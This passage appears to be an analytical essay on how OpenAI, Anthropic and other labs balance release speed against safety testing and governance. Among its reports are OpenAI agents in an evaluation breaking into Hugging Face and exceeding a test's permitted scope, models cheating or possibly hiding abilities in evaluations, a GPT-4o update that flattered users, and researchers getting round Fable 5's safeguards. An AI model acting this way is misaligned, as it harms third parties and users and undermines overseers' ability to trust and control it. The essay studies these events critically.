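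This approval delay did OpenAI little harm, because it had no product to sell and no customers waiting. In March 2019 it said it could do the most good by developing new technology rather than commercial products. The delay annoyed researchers, who couldn't check OpenAI's results without the code and training details.

### ChatGPT, released as a research preview

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models finished training in early 2022, and a team began building a chatbot at about the same time. Its first testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data. Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot was almost a last resort and that he hadn't known whether it would work. Most of the time between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT therefore went to development, which was slowed by doubts about whether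 anyone would find the product useful.

The safety review of ChatGPT was fairly light. Four of the people who built the chatbot described the review to Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. OpenAI's staff and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and trusted users gave feedback. The team then applied the standard it had used for earlier models. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that the main worry was invented facts, but that the team thought ChatGPT "should be good to go" if it was more truthful and safer than the language models already available. "Limited evaluations" suggested that it was, by a small margin.

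This relative standard is much easier to meet than the near-zero rate of fabrication that Amazon later wanted for Alexa. It is also sensible if the new product really replaces the old ones. Software developers had been able to use similar models for almost a year, so refusing to release ChatGPT would not have kept the technology from anyone determined to misuse it. But the comparison left out wider access, which was the main change. Schulman said that ChatGPT was not much more capable than its predecessors by standard tests, only more accessible and usable. A free web page that anyone could use would expose far more people to the same faults.

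OpenAI did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. Many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise that the company had launched it, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days and perhaps 100 million in two months. Any conclusions OpenAI had reached about the risks were therefore based on a much smaller release.

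### Why people accepted an experiment

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. The company warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", sometimes followed harmful instructions and could show bias. It asked people to report problems and offered them a chance to win up to $500 in credits for doing so.

OpenAI treats release as part of testing. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases a system, watches how people use it and corrects the faults. Jan Leike, who led research there on making AI do what its users want, told Heaven that it was very hard to foresee the real safety problems before people began using a system. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said that Google and Meta might have had equally good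 technology, but that OpenAI had gained an advantage from two years of public feedback. Early release could therefore shorten development as well as avoid an approval delay.

A small lab could do this more easily because the public expected less of it. A Google employee told the same reporters that people saw OpenAI as newer and fresher, with "fewer sins to pay for". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said a single false statement had become a big problem for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be right. Google also presented Bard as an early system, but investors still sold shares in its parent company over one wrong answer.

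OpenAI also had almost no existing business that a release could harm. Documents seen by Kahn projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. Under Arrow's argument about existing profits, OpenAI therefore had no reason to wait, and its need for money encouraged it to hurry. It was raising a large investment when it launched ChatGPT, although the company called the timing a coincidence.

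Meta's experience shows that calling a chatbot an experiment wasn't enough to attract users. Meta had released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT and kept it online even after it made racist comments. Yann LeCun complained that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", for example by changing the subject when a user mentioned religion. Meta's size hadn't stopped it from releasing an unfinished chatbot, but few people wanted to use the one it made.

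OpenAI could not call ChatGPT an experiment for long. By mid-January 2023 it was planning a paid version for businesses, and in March Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT was now a product. People had begun to rely on it, and mistakes that would have amused a few thousand testers could now mislead students, patients or customers.

### GPT-4 and its six months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The six months before the release later became the standard example of careful testing, although they included development as well as approval. It was also easier for OpenAI to wait then than it would be later. It already had the most popular chatbot in the world and no rival had released a clearly better model, so it lost few customers by waiting.

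Some of the public got access before the six months were over, because Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing on 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI's own release. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to review such launches. The strange conversations that followed suggest that some problems were still unsolved when Microsoft began its preview, or that its version lacked some of OpenAI's later corrections. The six months therefore included further work on the model as well as review.

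### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet it.

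Three people familiar with the work said some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three complained that nobody yet knew whether the model was safe.

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He acknowledged that OpenAI had squeezed the schedule, but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, booked human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. In April, he and OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

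The fallback was a good idea, and it makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI could have held the party whichever version it launched. It would also have made it easier for the testers to reject the new version, since they could do so without cancelling a major event. But a fallback helps only if the tests find the problem, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, a newly created panel that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to study the results.

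The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and nobody in the article claimed it was too dangerous to release. The employees objected that OpenAI was treating testing as an afterthought, which would matter more with a model that might fail. Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, another former employee, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid", but he had left in February, so he can't have been describing GPT-4o's final tests from the inside.

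The team member concluded, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI denied cutting corners and noted that it had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. It also promised to allow more time in future.

### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine its newest models, including the reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats these figures and quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." People familiar with the work believed that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

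The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair, because it sets the time individual testers had with o3 against the whole period between GPT-4's training and its release. But METR, an outside tester and non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a similar complaint on the record. It wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

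Short tests tend to make models look safer than they are. If testers find that a model can do something dangerous, the result holds however quickly they found it, but if they don't, they may not have tried the right tools or instructions yet. The effect is greatest for the newest models, which testers know least about.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. In 2026, OpenAI's automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards used far more computing time than any team of people could have supervised in 2023.

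But automation doesn't resolve the criticism that OpenAI had left out some tests altogether. The company had said it would train special versions of its models to see how much they could help with, for instance, a biological weapon, since a model may have abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. These tests need special data and outside experts, so faster software would not replace them.

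A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions of a model that engineers are still changing. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint saves time because evaluators can work while engineers finish the model. This is reasonable if the remaining changes are small and someone repeats the most important tests afterwards.

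On 15 April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, and the next day it released o3, the first model it assessed under the new version. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation among the critical risks. The new framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

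Testing improved in some respects later that year. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR called its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 a big step forward. An automated review of the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident in the results. METR was praising its own work, but the details support Heidecke's view that automation can make testing better as well as faster, at least when the developer gives evaluators enough information.

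### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

A week after releasing o3, OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's two accounts of the mistake are the best available description of how one of its releases went wrong. Lack of time was at most a small part of the problem.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined the ones that worked. One change in the April update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This change looked beneficial on its own, as did changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The combination of individually harmless changes had altered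 the model's personality, which is also a reason to be wary of the claim that a checkpoint is nearly identical to the final model.

OpenAI then gave the combined model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users liked the new model, but one of the measures was the thumbs-up, which had also been used in training. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it during training and approve of it in the trial, so the trial couldn't correct the training signal. A larger trial would not have helped. Even a thousandth of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users would be half a million people, enough to measure how many like a model, and adding more would not show whether it is good for them. OpenAI later admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

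The only warning came from the expert testers who had found the model slightly odd. Some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers studying related risks, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but its release process included no test for flattery. The people deciding on the release therefore had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against good numbers, and they approved it.

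Late on the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the worst of the flattery. It then began withdrawing the update. Most users had the flattering model for about four days, the first two without any correction.

The company then changed its rules for approving an update:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, as dangerous capabilities already could.
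- OpenAI committed itself to blocking a launch on the strength of experts' impressions or indirect measurements, even if a trial with users looks good.
- Someone has to approve the model's behaviour explicitly each time.
- Flattery got its own tests.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who have agreed to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

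In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, OpenAI gave its expert testers something close to a veto. A veto increases false rejections, but these do very little harm here, because people can keep using the current version if testers wrongly delay a good update for two weeks. With a major update about every ten weeks, OpenAI could accept that delay every time. A delay would do more harm if OpenAI were racing Google to release a new frontier model, and managers might then find it harder to act on a tester's unease.

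OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this a main concern. ChatGPT had attracted so many users that the kind of people using it had changed without the company noticing. A few days of bad behaviour were tolerable in 2022, when ChatGPT was a preview for people curious about AI, but by 2025 some of the people it flattered were in distress.

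### From a "code red" to a delayed model

OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. That is too little time to train a large new model from scratch, so work on GPT-5.2 must already have been well advanced. Google's code red three years earlier had ended its long refusal to release a chatbot. OpenAI had not been holding back a similar product, and its code red mainly moved staff from other projects to ChatGPT.

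Formally, more people at OpenAI can object to a release than in 2022. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of tests under the Preparedness Framework. By April 2025 Agarwal, who had helped prepare ChatGPT for launch, was leading the group. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release.

OpenAI and outside experts disagree about how strictly the company follows its own framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Outside safety experts argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or works against them, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said the framework did not require them in that case. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had these safeguards, this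 time for models that its own staff use on a large scale. Written conditions for release are much less useful if the company and its critics can interpret them so differently, because the company will usually decide what they mean when a launch is due.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to outpace the people defending computer systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Artificial Analysis had a score for GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, so the delay probably lasted less than eight weeks. This was mostly approval delay, as with GPT-2, because OpenAI held the model back over what it could do. But waiting was a much greater commercial risk this time, because OpenAI now had paying customers and several rivals with models of similar strength. The delay and the limited first release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, suggest that OpenAI's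 testing did not simply get shorter every year. The company moved quickly with models it thought were ordinary improvements and more slowly when it saw a specific danger.

Delaying a public release doesn't prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026). On 3 August, Britain's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the permitted scope of one of the institute's tests. The break-in didn't depend on public access to the models, so release review alone would have come too late to prevent it.

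### A proposal for shared limits

In September 2026 OpenAI described how far it had automated its own research and admitted that it did not yet know how to let AI systems improve themselves fully while keeping them safe, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

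OpenAI's history is the strongest argument for such an agreement. The company could spend nine months releasing GPT-2 and six months on GPT-4 because no rival was about to take its customers. Testers had less time with o3, when several competitors were in a position to take OpenAI's customers. If every leading lab has to stop at the same point, none falls behind by testing for longer.

The limits would need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with low perplexity tends to give high probability to the words that come next. Labs can calculate perplexity with little compute and compare it across models, provided that they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

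Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction. ChatGPT is an early example of the problem. OpenAI relied mainly on this kind of further training to turn GPT-3.5 into a product that a hundred million people wanted to use, and a limit on the underlying model's perplexity would not have reflected the difference.

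The labs would also have to agree on who decides whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and competing companies would have more reason to disagree about one another's models. The limits would also have to apply as soon as a lab starts using or testing a model internally, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an evaluation.

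## Anthropic: a small lab that held models back

Small labs can also hold back finished models, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude. The company was about a year old when it trained the model in the spring of 2022, and it had no product or famous name to protect, but it kept Claude for research. Four years later, as a much larger company, it withheld a far stronger model from the public.

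### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company decided to use the first Claude for safety research rather than public products, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It feared that rapid progress would set off races in which companies or countries release systems they can't trust.

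At least five months passed between Claude's training and ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's remark about the gap implies Claude was ahead of anything the public could use in 2022, so much of that time was probably delay in approving its release. But Anthropic gave this explanation in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success, when it had a reason to present coming second as a choice.

Anthropic did not estimate what it lost by holding Claude back. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, thought that releasing first would probably have brought the company a lot of investment and publicity. ChatGPT's early growth suggests they were right, though Claude might not have been as popular. One commenter doubted that the restraint had slowed anyone down, and thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or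 heard about a demonstration of Claude. OpenAI began building its chatbot in early 2022, so a demonstration of Claude is very unlikely to have prompted the project, but it could have hastened the release.

Google had worried that a chatbot might harm its users and its reputation, while Anthropic worried about how competitors would respond. Anthropic's reason for waiting largely disappears once a competitor has released something similar. Both companies were offering chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's reasoning also meant that it could never be the first to release, a restriction it later gave up. By June 2026 it was supplying selected customers with a model it considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

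### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework made up of if-then commitments. If a model gained a specific dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to ordinary models. ASL-3 added protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse by people with modest skills and resources. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

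The procedure began with tests. From October 2024, staff had to argue that a model was well short of each threshold, instead of relying on a list of tests fixed in advance. They had to repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of improvements in post-training. The interval was originally three months, which Anthropic said had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) also lists its own breaches from the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.

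Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. The officer is an employee who approves training and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of breaches and interprets the policy in doubtful cases. The chief executive and the officer then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

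With the approval rates used earlier to illustrate Sah and Stiglitz's argument, requiring two independent reviewers to agree would let through 9% of bad releases and block 19% of good ones. But the officer is not fully independent, because they work for a company the chief executive runs. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by letting employees report breaches anonymously and by sending any report about the officer's own conduct to at least one director.

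### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, without being certain that the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) describes the general problem as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

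Waiting for a clear answer could therefore have delayed a release almost indefinitely. Anthropic assumed the worst about the model's abilities and released it with the stronger safeguards. If the model was harmless, the company would block some innocent biology questions, a much smaller loss than withholding the model from everyone.

Anthropic could do this because it had started work on the safeguards early. It had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before the activation:

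- Vetted users, such as safety testers, would get different restrictions from the public.
- Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous content, would read questions and answers as they appeared.
- A cheap model would scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- Staff would respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

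Anthropic later judged that the burden of introducing ASL-3 had been reasonable. Building the safeguards while the model was still in development probably saved more time than a faster approval process could have.

The security half of ASL-3 is less reassuring. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves it had to guard against. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now it excluded every sophisticated insider and any employee whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that someone trying to make a bioweapon was more likely to jailbreak the model than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it had to meet the standard. Outsiders have less reason to trust criteria that a company can relax just before they apply.

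### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its general promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful research. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

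Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor has a similar model, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to hurry. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

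In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, a critic of the change who co-directs the AI Now Institute, described the original policy as a promise to stop building models that Anthropic could not control. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says one aim was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. The early versions had force because companies might have to stop. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it won't have to hold back a model if it misses one.

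Anthropic also promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. These reports give critics more to examine than before. Anthropic originally guaranteed an unredacted copy to every employee with ordinary clearance, but in July 2026 it changed the guarantee to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some details and the company's growth.

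Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would pass. It rejected that option and openly withdrew the promise, which was more honest. But the withdrawal removed the part of the policy most likely to stop a profitable release. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had also made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors' behaviour.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

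Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic held back a model that its policy allowed it to release. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The danger was that attackers would use such a model before anyone had fixed the flaws. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

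Anthropic gave access through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got the model, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and set a price for use beyond that. The restriction therefore cost Anthropic less than withholding the model entirely. It also brought publicity, and Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move".

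Companies that could repair their own code benefited most. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

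Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. On the same date, Anthropic's public count showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, of which 97 (6%) had been patched (Openwall, 2026). Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects.

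Anthropic says its count misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. But it may also have overestimated how many of its reports were valid. VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed flaws, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings were real. Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute provides some independent evidence against him. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

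On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Defenders had had Mythos Preview to themselves for 63 days. By convention, people who find a flaw give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, so even a maintainer who heard from Anthropic on the first day had less than the usual time. Mozilla fixed many flaws in that time, but most volunteers needed longer. Defenders kept some of their head start after the release because Fable 5 had classifiers that blocked most hacking requests.

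### When defenders should get a model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of release as a three-player game. An AI lab first commits to a release plan, which determines when a defender and an attacker each get the new model. Those two then race to patch or exploit a set of software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for people to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from the patch. A better model raises a player's chance of getting through each stage.

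A simplified example shows why the order of access matters. Suppose each difficult step takes four weeks with the old model and two with the new one. The defender must complete three such steps and then spend one more week shipping the patch, after which another quarter of users install it each week. The attacker must complete two such steps and then attacks every week. One unit of damage is the damage from a week of attacks when nobody has installed the patch.

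| Who has the new model | Damage over 10 weeks | Damage over 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 6.5 |
| Both sides | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the defender | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Giving the new model only to the defender is best over both ten and twenty weeks. Giving it to both sides is the worst choice over ten weeks, because the attacker finishes sooner, but over twenty weeks it does less damage than withholding the model from everyone. Landolt and colleagues similarly find that early access helps defenders, while equal access doesn't help and can harm them. Their game also lasts for a fixed period, so the harm from equal access may depend partly on the length of that period. In their model, the lab decides how long a head start to give defenders by weighing the benefit to them against what it loses by releasing later.

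Project Glasswing broadly followed this advice, but Mythos sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. If the new model halves only the time needed to find a flaw, the defender in the example ships a fix after 11 weeks instead of 7. The damage over ten weeks is then 2, the same as if nobody had the new model. A longer head start would have helped open-source projects, and so would more people to write and test patches.

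The paper has other limits. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each model's skills from panels of language models, and they assume that the lab controls who has the new capability. But Anthropic itself expected other companies to build similar models soon, so if a lab waits too long, attackers may already have got one elsewhere.

### The order that removed Fable 5

Like their successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 22 May it had said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Eighteen days later it launched Fable 5, after moving staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards.

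The US administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, an official told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. The information reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

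The Commerce Department based its order of 12 June on export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that day that the order barred foreigners from using the models, even those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

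Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon technique exposed nothing special, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back. But a government testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, and at least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work considered it defensive research, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

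Hoefer warns that most of what the public knows is second-hand, because the government didn't publish its letter. One report, based on a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this. If the group did gain access, the defenders' head start was smaller than it looked.

The government let selected American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

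Anthropic chose the 63 days of restricted access before Fable 5, and the government imposed the 19 days after its launch. If the company is right about the technique, the order was a false rejection, because attackers could get the same help from models already on sale. The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published any.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Altman's public comments and a Politico report make it less likely that OpenAI would have limited the release of GPT-5.6 without the government's request, and more likely that the government caused the whole thirteen-day delay. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* records that Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight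 of AI Systems* cites Politico's report that OpenAI had not originally planned a restriction.

President Trump's order setting up the voluntary framework explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing system. Critics with different politics think the government created one anyway. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that Axios reported a "green light" from the administration before GPT-5.6's wide release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the arrangement as involuntary approval in practice. The critics have a strong case, given how hard it would have been for OpenAI to refuse.

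Most of these critics would accept some government delays. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Transformer notes that Anthropic had argued for a government power to block unsafe releases. They object mainly to the lack of known rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described the process to Politico as an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to the restriction but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. RANE also warns that delays could help Chinese competitors.

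The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal website Lawfare, explained that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. The secrecy may itself lengthen delays. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 because it knew months in advance what it would need, and a developer that hasn't seen the government's conditions can't prepare for them in the same way.

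## xAI and DeepSeek: fast releases by young companies

Anthropic was more than two years old when it published its first policy on releasing models. By that age, xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, had each released several models, and neither had a long-established chain of reviewers whose approval it needed. Elon Musk founded xAI in the United States. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China, with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also founded. xAI has a very large supply of chips and a social network, X, where it can offer its chatbot, Grok. DeepSeek has a small research staff and gives away its models' weights.

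| | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Musk, since February 2026 through SpaceX | Liang |
| Staff | Twelve founders in 2023; about 1,500 data labellers alone by September 2025 | Under 200 in early 2025, by most estimates |
| First model | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Best-known fast release | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | R1, 20 January 2025 |
| Safety results for that model | Six weeks later | Eight months later |

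### How xAI moved so quickly

xAI presented Grok about eight months after Musk registered the company, and described it as a very early product with two months of training behind it. Musk's eleven co-founders included researchers from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, as The Next Web (2026) notes, so they didn't have to learn how to train a language model.

They soon had plenty of chips too. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for investors, reports that xAI took 122 days to bring the first part of its Colossus data centre online and 91 days for its successor, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison favours xAI because it converted existing industrial buildings, but the company clearly saved a lot of development time.

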